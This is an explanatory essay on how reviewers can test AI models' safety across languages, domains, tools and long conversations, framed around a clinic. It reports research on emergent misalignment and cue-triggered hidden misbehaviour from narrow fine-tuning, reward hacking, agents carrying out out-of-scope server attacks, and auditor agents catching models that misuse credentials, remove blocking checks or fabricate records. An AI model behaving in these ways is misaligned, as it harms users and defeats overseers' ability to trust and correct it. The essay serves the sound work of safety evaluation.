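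In one study, a model's accuracy differed by only 2 to 3 percentage points between the website and the API. Turning on web search lowered accuracy by up to 8 points and, on one benchmark, changed whether the website or the API scored higher. The model also refused some questions in one setting and answered them in another. Some of this variation is chance, since repeating a question in the same setting changed the answer for up to 21% of questions. The study covers only one product and multiple-choice questions, but it shows that even an ordinary search tool can shift the results of a safety test.

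### The format of tool descriptions

Cartagena and Teixeira suspect that the gap comes from safety training, which mostly rewards good text and can leave misbehaviour in agent tasks uncorrected. They didn't examine the models' internals, but Pan and colleagues did, and found a more specific cause that developers may be able to fix.

They began with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that refused 58% of harmful requests in chat and 3% when set up as an agent. They then added the parts of the agent set-up one at a time in three small models. At each stage, they used AUC scores, where higher is better, to measure how well the refusal signal from chat separated harmful from harmless requests inside the model.

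| What the model reads | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request in chat | 0.927 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| Plus a description of the agent's role | 0.933 | 0.894 | 0.916 |
| Plus instructions for using tools | 0.891 | 0.863 | 0.885 |
| Plus tool descriptions in the usual format | 0.740 | 0.786 | 0.815 |
| The same, with tool descriptions in plain text | 0.885 | 0.845 | 0.898 |
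| The same, in the usual format but with nonsense words | 0.776 | 0.770 | 0.827 |

The tool descriptions caused most of the loss of separation, mainly through their format rather than their meaning. Developers usually write them in a nested format of brackets and labels that software can read. When Pan and colleagues rewrote them as plain text, the models recovered between half and four fifths of the lost separation. Keeping the format but replacing the meaningful words with nonsense helped little or not at all. They suggest that training on tool use may teach models to act whenever this format appears.

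If they are right, reviewers could estimate the loss from a sample of existing tools, and developers could repair much of it without knowing which tools users will attach, because future tools will probably use the same format.

Pan and colleagues built such a repair, in which the model first reads the request with plain-text tool descriptions and judges whether carrying it out would be unsafe. Only requests that pass this check go on to the normal agent set-up. Across four models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash, the average refusal rate on AgentHarm's harmful tasks rose from 23.8% to 70.6%. When the same check used the usual format, the rate rose only to 45.0%, so a little over half of the improvement came from the plain text. In a separate benchmark, the success rate of planted instructions fell from 25.6% to 2.5%.

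The repair still let through about 29% of the harmful tasks. The paper also plays down how much the check hurt performance on harmless tasks. The published accuracy figures imply that the models handled about 98% of these correctly without the check and about 89% with it.

In four of their five models, Gupta and colleagues also found a weaker refusal signal when tools were present. But the weaker signal is only part of the problem. Restoring it to its strength in chat removed 90% of the unsafe calls in Gemma, but only 13–34% in the other four models. The unsafe calls disappeared mostly because the models stopped calling tools altogether, and at least 80% of the calls they still made were unsafe.

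### Permissions outside the model

Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, argue that training a model to refuse is the wrong approach to harmful actions. Deleting a customer's record is fine if the right person asked for it and harmful otherwise, and the words of the call are the same in both cases. They write the condition for a properly authorised action a as

auth(a) ⊆ A

where auth(a) is the authority that the action uses, A is the authority that the user granted, and ⊆ means that the first lies entirely within the second. They want software outside the model to hold A and compare every call with it. The software would then allow the call, narrow it or pass it to a person. Security engineers call this *least privilege*: a program gets only the access it needs for its task.

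Limiting access rights could save reviewers a lot of work. Suppose the clinic's booking tool can create appointments only for the patient who has logged in. Reviewers then don't have to test whether the model would cancel another patient's appointment in each language, domain and modality, because the tool doesn't allow it. In the earlier example with 12 domains, 3 modalities and 20 languages, a new tool adds 720 cells to the full grid, but for harms that access rights can prevent, reviewers only have to check one additional set of rights.

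Li and Zhao cite evidence that models are bad at limiting themselves. In one study, a model trained to resist planted instructions deleted an account in 78% of a group of attacks, although the original model refused. In another, models used only the access they needed from start to finish on fewer than 15% of ordinary requests. They often chose a broad tool because a narrow one required more details, such as the name of a folder.

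Cartagena and Teixeira tested enforcement outside the model, using software that blocked forbidden calls and removed private data from the tools' results. The models attempted forbidden calls about as often as before, though the experiment could have missed a change of less than about 10 percentage points. Leaks fell by 6 points for Claude and by 31 for GLM. But by a rough calculation, GLM still leaked private data in about a third of runs, so someone also has to test the enforcement software. Yu and colleagues add that reviewers should count blocked attempts, since effective blocking can otherwise hide that a model keeps attempting forbidden calls.

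Checking calls one at a time also misses harm that builds up over several calls. In the simulated bank, each $1,000 transfer was within the limit, and only a rule that totalled the transfers would have caught the split payment. Cartagena and Teixeira cite a study in which attackers combined individually harmless calls into harmful sequences more than 90% of the time.

Access rights can't show whether an action is good, either. If the model books an urgent case for three weeks later, it is still acting within the authority the clinic gave it. Reviewers still have to test for mistakes like this, and they may need medical knowledge to recognise them. Li and Zhao also leave open how to specify A for an open-ended task, and how permissions should pass from one agent to another.

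Li and Zhao's claim that training can't make actions safe goes too far. It assumes that the model is never given information about what the user has authorised, but users and businesses can often provide it. Instructions about authorisation improved all six models in the GAP tests. The Llama model in the simulated bank was given its limit and broke it anyway, which is a good reason for outside enforcement, but not the one Li and Zhao give.

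### Agents in nine languages

The government institutes that tested chat models in ten languages later ran a joint exercise on agents, which shows how tools and languages together multiply the work of checking. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks about fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with 132 simulated tools. The institutes translated the tasks and tools from English into eight other languages and ran each of two models once on every task in every language. People then had to assess 2,808 runs, reading the tool calls and reasoning as well as the answers.

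Translating the tools was harder than translating the tasks. If a translator changed a name in a task but not in the matching tool, the tool could fail, and the failure might be blamed on the model. Adding a language therefore meant adapting 132 tools, and a new tool would have needed nine versions. Machine translation was not reliable enough, so people had to check the results.

The larger model passed 46% of tasks on average, ranging from 33% to 57% across languages, and the smaller one passed 23%, ranging from 14% to 35%. The larger model did better in English than in other languages, but the smaller one did not, and no language was consistently safer across kinds of task. The highest of these rates, 57%, was still below the rate for the worst category in the chat exercise.

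The two exercises used different models and tasks, and a low pass rate can have causes other than dangerous behaviour. A model failed a harmful task if it carried out any part of it, but it could fail a harmless task by refusing or by using the tools badly. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks failed because of errors in execution. A more capable model would avoid many of those errors, but might also complete more of the harmful tasks.

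Automatic graders did worse than in the chat exercise. One disagreed with people on 15–36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23–41%. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili, although Swahili had among the lowest disagreement in the chat exercise. The two exercises used different models as graders, so the comparison is rough, but the clinic shouldn't assume that a grader it has checked on Swahili conversations can also grade Swahili bookings.

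### Long conversations

Problems can also develop over many steps when the model has no tools. According to Business Standard, Anthropic argues in a paper of 13 November 2026 that tests with one request and one answer miss such problems. Its example is a user who gradually presents a romance scam as an attempt to find a partner for a widowed relative. Each question may look harmless, and the user's intention is clear only from the whole conversation.

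Anthropic recommends having another AI model play the user and respond to the tested model's answers. The tested model fails if any of its answers is inappropriate. This is a sensible standard, but it makes failure rates depend on the length of the conversation. If each answer independently has a 1% chance of being inappropriate, the model will fail about 18% of conversations with 20 answers (1 − 0.99^20).

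Anthropic's results suggest that single answers can give a misleading picture of a model's behaviour. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single requests involving clear risk. In longer conversations about suicide and self-harm, the later Opus 4.6 responded appropriately in 64% of cases and Mythos Preview in 94%, according to *Section 8*, an outside summary of Anthropic's test report on Mythos Preview. The tests differ in more than length, so the gap between 98.6% and 64% doesn't measure the effect of length alone.

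Testing conversations of different lengths also adds to the number of tests. *CompanionSafe* (2026), a study of AI companions, generated a new set of 1,300 dialogues at each of four lengths (one, three, five and seven turns), for a total of 5,200. If the companion answers once per turn, it gives 20,800 answers, compared with 1,300 in a single-turn test.

Reviewers may not need to repeat each test with different simulated users. *FIGS* (2026), which measures how often models flatter or give in to users, swapped the model that played the user for two others. The rate stayed at 38–42% for one tested model, 67–72% for a second and 57–64% for a third. Each rate came from 100 conversations, so the experiment could have missed differences of several percentage points. It also compared simulated users only with each other, and real patients may behave differently from all of them.

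Reviewers of long conversations also have to decide what to measure. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026) tested ten current models as the seller in an online marketplace scam, and eight carried out the conversational part. Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus and GPT rarely refused, so a test that counted refusals would have scored them all about the same. They did better when the researchers checked whether the buyer came to harm. Meta's Muse behaved most usefully, warning the buyer directly. Some models may have behaved well because the set-up looked artificial. In nine conversations, Opus wrote in its reasoning that the payment address was probably part of a simulation.

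## Whether one disposition governs behaviour in every setting

When the Mombasa clinic hires a nurse who is honest with patients in English, nobody checks her honesty again before she speaks to patients in Swahili. The least laborious way to review a general-purpose model would rely on the same reasoning. Developers train a model to show a consistent character, which they often describe in a document called a constitution or model specification. If that one disposition produces the model's conduct in every domain, language and tool, reviewers can examine the disposition without checking each combination separately. When a 21st language is added, they would need to check that the model understands it, but not recheck how the model behaves.

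The factor studies can't establish whether one disposition governs a model's behaviour in every setting, because they compare models with each other, and such a disposition has to exist within a single model. It also has to be visible in the settings that reviewers test. A model that is honest only when observed could pass the same tests as one that is always honest.

### Soares and Millidge on what generalises

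The theoretical dispute is older than most of the experiments. It concerns a system's *capabilities* (what it can do) and its *alignment* (whether it pursues the goals its developers intended). Either one *generalises* if it holds in situations unlike those in training. Soares (2022) argues in *A central AI alignment problem* that capabilities generalise further than alignment.

Soares argues that good thinking is much the same everywhere. Many different training tasks teach the same lessons about reasoning accurately and planning well because one logical structure underlies them all, just as one set of rules for addition covers anything people count. A system that has learned enough of these lessons can apply them in fields where nobody trained it. Learning to plan well doesn't give the system the right goals, though, because a good planner can plan towards almost any end. Soares therefore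 treats the goal as a free parameter that nothing pushes towards what the developers wanted. Ability may even work against alignment, since a good planner can work out that being switched off would stop it from reaching almost any goal.

Soares's main example is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, and this gave people hunger and sexual desire. When people became clever enough to understand genetic fitness, they didn't adopt it as their aim, and they invented condoms. Soares also imagines a company, OpenMind, that trains a system in games and simulations to accept being shut down and to answer moral questions correctly. The company decides that alignment was easy. The system then becomes capable in settings far outside its training, but its acceptance of shutdown doesn't carry over to them. A reviewer would say that OpenMind had sampled only situations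 in which the system was still weak.

Evolution is a single case, and natural selection couldn't foresee problems or adjust its methods. Soares accepts that human developers therefore have a better chance, and says he is summarising his position more than arguing for it. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* makes the related claim that neural network training favours simple solutions, which helps clever behaviour to generalise more than it helps aligned behaviour.

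Millidge (2024), in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, takes the opposite view, arguing that judging an outcome is easier than bringing it about. For example, checking a proof takes less work than finding one, and young children know whether they like what has happened long before they can arrange for it to happen. When language models are trained, the part that scores answers works even though it is often a small addition to a much larger model. A system that is unsure whether something is good can also assume that it's bad and usually lose little, whereas a planner has no equally easy way to handle uncertainty. And people write about their values constantly, so a language model learns them with almost no extra training.

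All of this supports the claim that models will *understand* human values in new situations, which Soares had already set aside. He regards a model's skill at moral questions as weak evidence either way, because a system can learn what people want without wanting it. Millidge admits that he doesn't fully understand how to instil values that drive a system's behaviour. He also warns that a system trained hard to please a scoring model may find that model's mistakes. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a review of the debate, tries to reconcile the two claims, partly by asking how much supervision the AI works under, and is mostly pessimistic.

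Reviewers need to know how models behave, so Millidge's argument helps them less than it first appears to. In the tool experiments, models refused requests in chat and then carried them out with tools. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) mentions OpenAI agents that attacked the servers of the AI company Hugging Face even though they had noted in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope. These cases don't prove Soares right, since his prediction concerns systems far more capable than those in any experiment. But researchers can already test the narrower question of whether training in one setting changes behaviour in others.

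### Narrow training with broad effects

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Betley and colleagues that provides striking evidence for a shared disposition. The researchers trained GPT-4o further on example answers to programming requests. The answers contained insecure code that the user had not asked for, and they gave no warning about it. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*.

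To measure how often a model gives misaligned answers, researchers ask it a fixed list of open questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", perhaps 100 times each. A second model scores every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. In one typical version, researchers discard answers that score below 50 for coherence and report the share of the rest that score below 30 for alignment.

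That rate depends heavily on the choice of questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the original figure of about 20% came from eight questions the researchers picked after seeing interesting answers. On 48 questions they had fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models, with 240 new prompts. They trained each open model twice on insecure code and twice on secure code. The secure code served as a control, because any further training can make a model somewhat less aligned. The table shows how much lower the models trained on insecure code scored for alignment than those trained on secure code, on a scale from 0 to 10.

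| Model | Parameters | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (could be chance) | 2.29 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (could be chance) | 2.06 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (could be chance) | 1.00 |
| Seven others | 4–120 billion | no effect | no effect |

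The effect was clear in GPT-4o, where deception rose by 23 percentage points. Only two of the 12 open models, both very large, showed it in both runs. The correlation between model size and the strength of the effect was 0.67.

Small models can also become broadly misaligned after training on narrow bad examples. In *ContextLift*, Mai and Kaczér (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, on bad advice about security, law or medicine, and it then gave misaligned answers to general questions 34–38% of the time. Training the same model on insecure code produced a rate of only 5%. So how far misalignment spreads depends on the subject of the bad examples as well as the size of the model.

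Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that narrow training led to broad misalignment, but that the misalignment varied from question to question. A model's internal response to a question before the training partly predicted how badly it would answer afterwards. The training also shifted the model's internal state in overlapping directions on training prompts and unrelated test prompts, which is consistent with a shared mechanism.

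Good initial behaviour doesn't seem to protect a model from becoming misaligned through narrow training. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), all four models became misaligned after narrow training on bad examples, including those that had scored best beforehand. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, models that started out better aligned lost more alignment, though this may only mean that some models are more sensitive to any extra training.

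Bad behaviour can come from *reinforcement learning* as well as from example answers that somebody wrote. In reinforcement learning, a program scores a model's attempts at a task, and training favours whatever scores well. Sometimes the model learns to exploit a flaw in the scoring, which researchers call *reward hacking*. For example, a model asked to fix faulty code might make it handle only the test cases and leave the fault in place. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) independently confirmed that learning to reward hack makes a model misbehave more widely, with results averaged over four or five training runs for each condition.

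The most capable models used in these replications were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, none of which is a leading model of 2026. If the correlation with size continues, newer models may be more prone to the effect, but developers train and monitor them differently.

### Whether good training spreads too

The affordable-review argument needs good conduct to spread as well. Here the evidence is more mixed.

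In an experiment reported on its alignment blog, OpenAI added a small amount of data about beneficial traits to a model's ordinary training. The model became more truthful, more transparent and more open to correction, and it improved on dozens of separate evaluations, including ones for reward hacking and harmful advice. This is good evidence that different kinds of behaviour are linked, but weaker evidence that behaviour carries over from one domain to another, because the added data already covered health, education, science, law, engineering and economics.

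Anthropic tested a method that trains a model first on text about its specification and then on examples of good conduct. The combination reduced misbehaviour in agent tests unlike the training examples, and it worked better than the examples alone at every dataset size tested, from 1,250 to 80,000 examples. But OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that a related method had an effect only in settings close to its training data. In more realistic chat and agent tests, a model trained on documents about well-behaved AI scored about the same as one trained on documents about badly behaved AI.

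Khursheed and colleagues tested how a good character holds up when later training pushes against it. They trained an open model to follow a short constitution, then used reinforcement learning to reward breaking some of its rules. One experiment rewarded answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems, and another rewarded cheating on coding tasks. The models learned both behaviours, though somewhat more slowly for the harmful requests. Part of the character survived, and the models still cheated less on tasks unlike the coding exercises than the original model did after the same reinforcement learning.

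The models also produced more reasoning that their rules didn't cover the request. A reviewer who asked such a model about its principles might get excellent answers. But after this treatment, the model's general disposition had exceptions that a test of that disposition would miss.

### Directions inside the model

Reviewers might avoid some of these problems by measuring a disposition directly instead of inferring it from answers. One attempt uses a *persona vector*, which researchers calculate in much the same way as the refusal direction, but from examples that show a trait, such as flattering the user, and examples that don't. They can then check how far the model's state lies along the vector, or push the state along it to strengthen or weaken the trait. In Qureshi's summary of an interview with Owain Evans, one of the researchers behind *Conditional misalignment*, the vector is like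 an internal dial that gives some control over the behaviour but doesn't explain everything a model represents about an idea such as "evil".

If one disposition governed everything, the arrows for different traits should mostly point the same way. *May research note: mapping the space of LLM values* (2026) computed them for 20 values and found rough clusters that separated behavioural values from ideological ones and positive values from negative ones. Similar clusters appeared in several models. This looks more like a handful of dispositions than a single one, so a reviewer would need to take several measurements.

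Many languages seem to share a refusal direction. Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) report in *When Safety Speaks a Language* that Wang and colleagues, in the earlier *Refusal direction is universal across safety-aligned languages*, took this direction from English and found that it worked in 14 languages, where the corresponding directions were nearly parallel. This is strong evidence for a shared disposition. But Oppong and colleagues found almost none of the English signal in Twi, Hausa and Amharic, so the direction probably isn't shared by every low-resource language.

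Upadhyaya and Sikdar tried to explain such differences by looking at smaller pieces of the model. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that rewrites a model's internal numbers as a combination of *features*. Each feature has its own direction, and only a few of the thousands of features are active at any moment. The researchers gave three open models potentially harmful questions about technology in eight languages and labelled each answer as harmful or harmless. They then picked the five features that best predicted a harmful answer and the five that best identified the question's language.

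To see whether a model keeps harm and language apart, they compared the directions of the two groups:

overlap = average over the five harm features h of [ the highest cos(h, l) among the five language features l ]

Here cos(h, l) is 1 if the two directions are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. A high overlap means the model represents harmfulness partly in the same directions as the language.

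They then switched off the harm features while the models answered in Hindi.

| Model | Overlap of harm and Hindi | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after | Fully fluent answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.518 | 27.2% | 8.2% | 76.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.541 | 50.9% | 19.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.041 | 10.9% | 7.5% | 95.4% |

Harmful answers fell in all three models. Llama and Qwen also wrote much less of their output in Hindi, while Gemma continued to write fluent Hindi. In another test, the researchers replaced Vietnamese harm features with Chinese ones. The share of Vietnamese in the output fell by 61 percentage points in Qwen, where the features of the two languages were very similar, and by less than one point in Llama, where they weren't.

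When the Qwen test was repeated with features chosen to be nearly perpendicular to language, the model kept answering in Vietnamese, but harmful answers fell by 12% instead of 20%. This control makes it more plausible that the overlap with language causes the side effects.

Three models are too few to establish a rule, though. Qwen has a slightly higher overlap than Llama in the Hindi test but kept slightly more of its fluency, contrary to the theory. Gemma's side effects may also have been small because the intervention had little effect on that model. And according to the paper's discussion, refusal depends more on language than harm detection does in Llama and Qwen, but its measurements for the later layers mostly show the opposite.

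Still, the results suggest that a disposition may be only partly shared across settings. The same repair had no side effects in one model but changed the language of the answers in another, and scores on a refusal test would not have revealed the difference. English safety features also had the least in common with those of the other languages, so tests run mainly in English may be a poor guide to behaviour in other languages.

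### Misalignment that appears only with a cue

Developers can repair emergent misalignment by mixing good examples in with the bad ones, or by training the model on good examples afterwards. They can also use *inoculation prompting*, which adds an instruction to the training examples that makes the bad behaviour look permitted or expected. Dubiński and colleagues found that these methods work on the standard questions, but that the model can still be misaligned on prompts that resemble the bad training data.

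In their simplest experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes. A fifth were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were ordinary recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user said "Hey I feel bored on a fishing trip", and 4.3% were when a user asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry. The training data contained nothing about boredom or money.

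The table adds results for other repairs. The first four rows come from Dubiński and colleagues and the last three from Mai and Kaczér. The cue for insecure code is an instruction to write the answer as a Python string, except in the third row, where the cue is a note that the request is for a class. For bad advice, the cue is a sentence about the user's situation.

| Model | Bad data and repair | Misaligned, standard questions | Misaligned, with a cue |
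|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% insecure code, 80% good chat | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% insecure code, 80% good chat | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | Insecure code that users requested for teaching | near 0% | 7.1% |
| GPT-4o | Insecure code, then 10,000 good chats | near 0% | 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Bad security advice, with safety data mixed in | 1.9% | 18.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Bad legal advice, with safety data mixed in | 2.9% | 41.9% |
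| Qwen2.5-7B | Bad medical advice, with safety data mixed in | 5.6% | 58.2% |

The amount of hidden misalignment varies widely. Training GPT-4o on ten thousand good chats after the bad training removed nearly all of its misalignment, even when the cue was present, but mixing safety data into the small Qwen model's training mostly hid the misalignment.

The last row would worry the clinic most, because the cue in that experiment is one sentence in which the user describes a medical situation, without requesting anything, before asking an ordinary question. Almost every message to the clinic contains such a sentence. A reviewer using a general test would report a rate of misaligned answers of about 6%, but patients who mention a symptom and then ask about something else might get a misaligned answer more than half the time.

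Inoculation prompting can also leave behaviour that rarely appears until an instruction triggers it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a small set of answers that match Hitler's biography, under the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". The resulting models almost never claimed to be Hitler without an instruction. They nearly always did with the training instruction, and many also did when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters". Results varied widely between training runs, and with a different inoculation prompt, far fewer instructions triggered the behaviour. In the bad cases, a business that wrote a sensible standing instruction could trigger behaviour that the developer had never seen in tests.

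The same thing can happen outside such artificial set-ups. Dubiński and colleagues cite a 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, in which a model that had learned to reward hack was still misaligned in some contexts after later training on human feedback. Inoculation prompting substantially reduced the spread of misalignment in that study, and Anthropic has used the method to train its products. Dubiński and colleagues found that the method leaves less misalignment when a model trains on its own answers, as it does in reinforcement learning. After GPT-4.1 had learned to give wrong answers to trivia questions, repeating the inoculation prompt produced misaligned answers 12% of the time if it had trained on its own answers and 22% if it had trained on another model's.

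Mai and Kaczér offer a simple explanation for the effect of the cues. In the mixed training data, medical situations appear only with bad answers and never in the safety examples, so the model can predict a bad answer from the situation alone, whatever the user is asking. They tested this by copying half of the safety examples and adding to each copy a sentence from the fine-tuning data that described a user's situation, leaving the good answers unchanged. With no increase in training data, misalignment fell from 58.2% to 12.8% after a medical cue and from 41.9% to 6.1% after a legal one. Even adding sentences from everyday chats instead produced about three quarters of the improvement.

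This strongly supports the explanation, at least in one small model. It also means that cues aren't arbitrary, so somebody who knows the training data can guess many of them, but an outside reviewer usually doesn't have that data. The repair limits only how far the behaviour spreads. When asked for medical advice, the repaired model still gave bad advice 99% of the time, as it had been trained to do.

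### Detecting a fault and reopening old results

When a fault spreads across settings, reviewers can find it in almost any of them. If a model gives misaligned answers to 20% of general questions, reviewers who ask 14 independent questions have a 96% chance of seeing at least one such answer. If the rate is 6%, they need 49 questions for a 95% chance. They can ask in whatever language and domain they find easiest, which is the benefit claimed in the affordable-review argument.

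The number of tests reviewers need depends heavily on how often the prompts contain the cue that triggers misbehaviour. The GPT-4o model trained on 20% insecure code misbehaved 22.3% of the time when it had to answer as a Python string. Suppose it never misbehaves otherwise. If 1% of the test prompts ask for that format, the overall failure rate is 0.22%, and reviewers need about 1,340 tests for a 95% chance of seeing one failure. If no prompts ask for it, no amount of testing will reveal the problem. A reviewer who knows about the insecure code and puts the cue in every prompt needs only 12 tests for the same 95% chance. Information about how a developer trained the model can therefore help reviewers far more than additional testing, if the developer shares it.

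When behaviour spreads across settings, every later change to the model also takes more work to check. Suppose the clinic's developer trains the model further on a few thousand of the clinic's old medical answers, some of them bad. If cells were independent, the reviewers would have to recheck only the medical ones, which are 900 of the 10,800 cells in the earlier example with 12 domains and one tool at a time. But if behaviour is shared, a change aimed at medicine can alter the model's honesty about tax or its use of the booking tool, so the old results for all 10,800 cells are in doubt. Extra training to make models sound warm similarly led to more errors across unrelated subjects.

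A quick screen of about 50 general questions would catch a large change of this sort. It would be too small to show whether a failure that used to happen once in 10,000 requests now happens once in 1,000, and it would miss any behaviour that appears only in response to a specific cue.

The results may not even hold for a later stage of the same training run. In one of Schreiber and Goldstein's runs, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the narrow task by step 8 of 40, with no measurable loss of alignment. By the end of the run it was badly misaligned, so a team that reviewed the model at step 8 and released the version from step 40 would have missed the problem. In five of the seven runs where misalignment appeared, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the new skill. Stopping early is a simple precaution, but developers have to test for misalignment at several points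 during training to know when to stop.

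## Choosing what to check, and checking a successor model

OpenAI writes in *How we measure alignment* that nobody can put a model in every environment it might encounter, so the company relies on tests and observations in a limited number of settings. Somebody has to choose those settings, and choose again when a new model arrives.

### What developers and outsiders test now

Leading developers usually publish a *system card* with a new model, reporting how they tested it and what they found. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows roughly where the effort went. About 50 of the 70 pages before its section on dangerous capabilities deal with alignment or *monitorability*, which is how easily an overseer can spot misbehaviour, for instance by reading the model's reasoning. Health gets about two pages and images about one. Some tests concern particular users, tasks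 or tools, such as people under 18, coding and a broken search tool. No heading in these pages mentions a language, sound or video, though some of the tests may include them.

OpenAI's *Deployment safety* lists separate cards for some other products, including its image generator. A clinic whose patients type, speak and send photographs would therefore have to read several cards, and might still find no test of all three used together.

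The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 names about a dozen areas, including biological weapons, cyberattacks, surveillance, child safety, mental health and elections. Nearly all are kinds of harm rather than subjects such as insurance or tax. The summary also names two tool settings: Claude Code, for programming, and computer use, where the model operates a computer. OpenAI's tests of its newer GPT-6.2 models cover five kinds of alignment failure, such as getting round restrictions and misleading users about obstacles. OpenAI says it is still working to cover more of the software around its models, more realistic research work and longer interactions.

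The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the company Gray Swan, has 17 benchmarks in nine risk areas and reports on 78 models. Four of the areas are catastrophic risks, such as chemical weapons and loss of control, and the other five are more ordinary, such as data protection and bias. Coverage is uneven even on this fairly short list. The chemical misuse benchmark has results for 54 models and the reward hacking benchmark for 20. Among the newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra has 16 results and Google's Gemini 4 Neon has eight.

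According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often*, Gray Swan pays for its own public assessments and keeps editorial control, though it has also developed 12 safety tests with the chip maker Nvidia. It doesn't seem to have favoured Nvidia, whose Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had the worst result on planted instructions, with a 94.3% chance of compromise across 15 attacks.

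The tracker and the cards are organised mainly by harm, which makes sense for people worried about catastrophes. But a model that recognises a rash but uses the wrong Swahili word for it doesn't clearly fit any of Gray Swan's nine areas.

### Spending a fixed number of tests

Suppose the clinic's reviewers can run 3,000 tests, and patients make three kinds of request. Most ask ordinary questions in English, some ask them in Swahili, and a few parents ask what dose of a drug to give a baby. The reviewers could divide the tests in proportion to use. Or they could divide them in proportion to use multiplied by the harm a mistake does, with a guess that a wrong dose is 100 times as bad as another mistake. The table applies the rule of three to both plans.

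| Request | Share of use | Tests by usage | Limit if all pass | Tests by severity | Limit if all pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions in English | 80% | 2,400 | 0.13% | 1,206 | 0.25% |
| Questions in Swahili | 19% | 570 | 0.53% | 286 | 1.0% |
| Doses for babies | 1% | 30 | 10% | 1,508 | 0.2% |

Testing by usage best shows what the average patient experiences, but it gives almost no information about the doses. Testing by severity fixes that, but the number of dose tests then depends on a guess about how bad a wrong dose is. If the reviewers had rated a wrong dose 10 times as bad instead of 100 times, they would have run only 275 dose tests.

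OpenAI has gone furthest in testing by usage. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes a method in which the new model continues recent real conversations, with identifying details removed. For tasks with tools, a second model simulates the tools' responses, using records of the original session. OpenAI's *Safety Overview* for GPT-6 Astra reports a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol, another OpenAI model. The tasks and their mix came from real use, so nobody had to invent them.

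But that mix reflects past use. If the clinic has served only people who type in English, its records contain no Swahili voice messages, and a new model that handles them well will attract patients who want to send them. OpenAI also warns that its internal traffic reflects how its own researchers work, and that some serious failures are too rare to appear in ordinary use.

Outsiders don't have the records, but they may be able to use WildChat, a public collection of conversations, instead. To test this, OpenAI had five of its models write new final answers for about 100,000 WildChat conversations, then compared the rates of 19 kinds of bad behaviour with its estimates for real traffic. The worry is that people's use of AI has changed since they wrote these conversations, which may no longer provoke the same failures.

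Choosing checks by severity has its own gap, because it misses harm that looks minor in each case. A reviewer who works down a list of catastrophes, such as nerve agents, will not reach an appointment booked three weeks late. Sorting languages or subjects into tiers, as the Frontier Model Forum proposes for languages, at least guarantees each one a few tests, though the bottom tier still relies on transfer.

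Reviewers can also look where they expect trouble. OpenAI uses *auditor agents*, AI systems that search for misbehaviour, and gives them a lot of computing power to alter tasks, watch the response and try again. These agents have caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and fabricating replacement records without telling the user. LASER, a method listed in OpenAI's *Research and Releases*, combines a quick classifier with reasoning models to select the conversations most worth evaluating. In *M3-Test*, checking where other models had failed found far more of the fragile questions than checking at random, so targeted checks can be a very good use of limited resources.

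A targeted search like this doesn't measure the overall failure rate. Suppose a classifier picks the 1,000 most suspicious of 100,000 conversations, and judges find 100 bad answers among them. The overall rate is at least 0.1%, but it could be far higher if the classifier missed a whole type of failure. If the judges also read 3,000 of the other 99,000 at random and find nothing wrong, then by the rule of three there are probably no more than about 99 bad answers among those 99,000. That puts the overall rate probably between 0.1% and 0.2%. I expect most reviewers to do best by combining the two methods, using the targeted search to find faults and the random sample to estimate how many it could have missed.

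### Harms that nobody listed

All these rules choose among cases that somebody has already thought of or recorded. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, argues that the larger problem is the difference between the users a test's designers had in mind and the people who end up using the model. Gaikwad calls this the *threat-model coverage gap*, where a threat model is the list of harms, attacks and settings that a test covers. Automated attackers now find more weaknesses than human ones on standard benchmarks, and do so more cheaply, but they search a list that the developers wrote and won't reveal what is missing from it.

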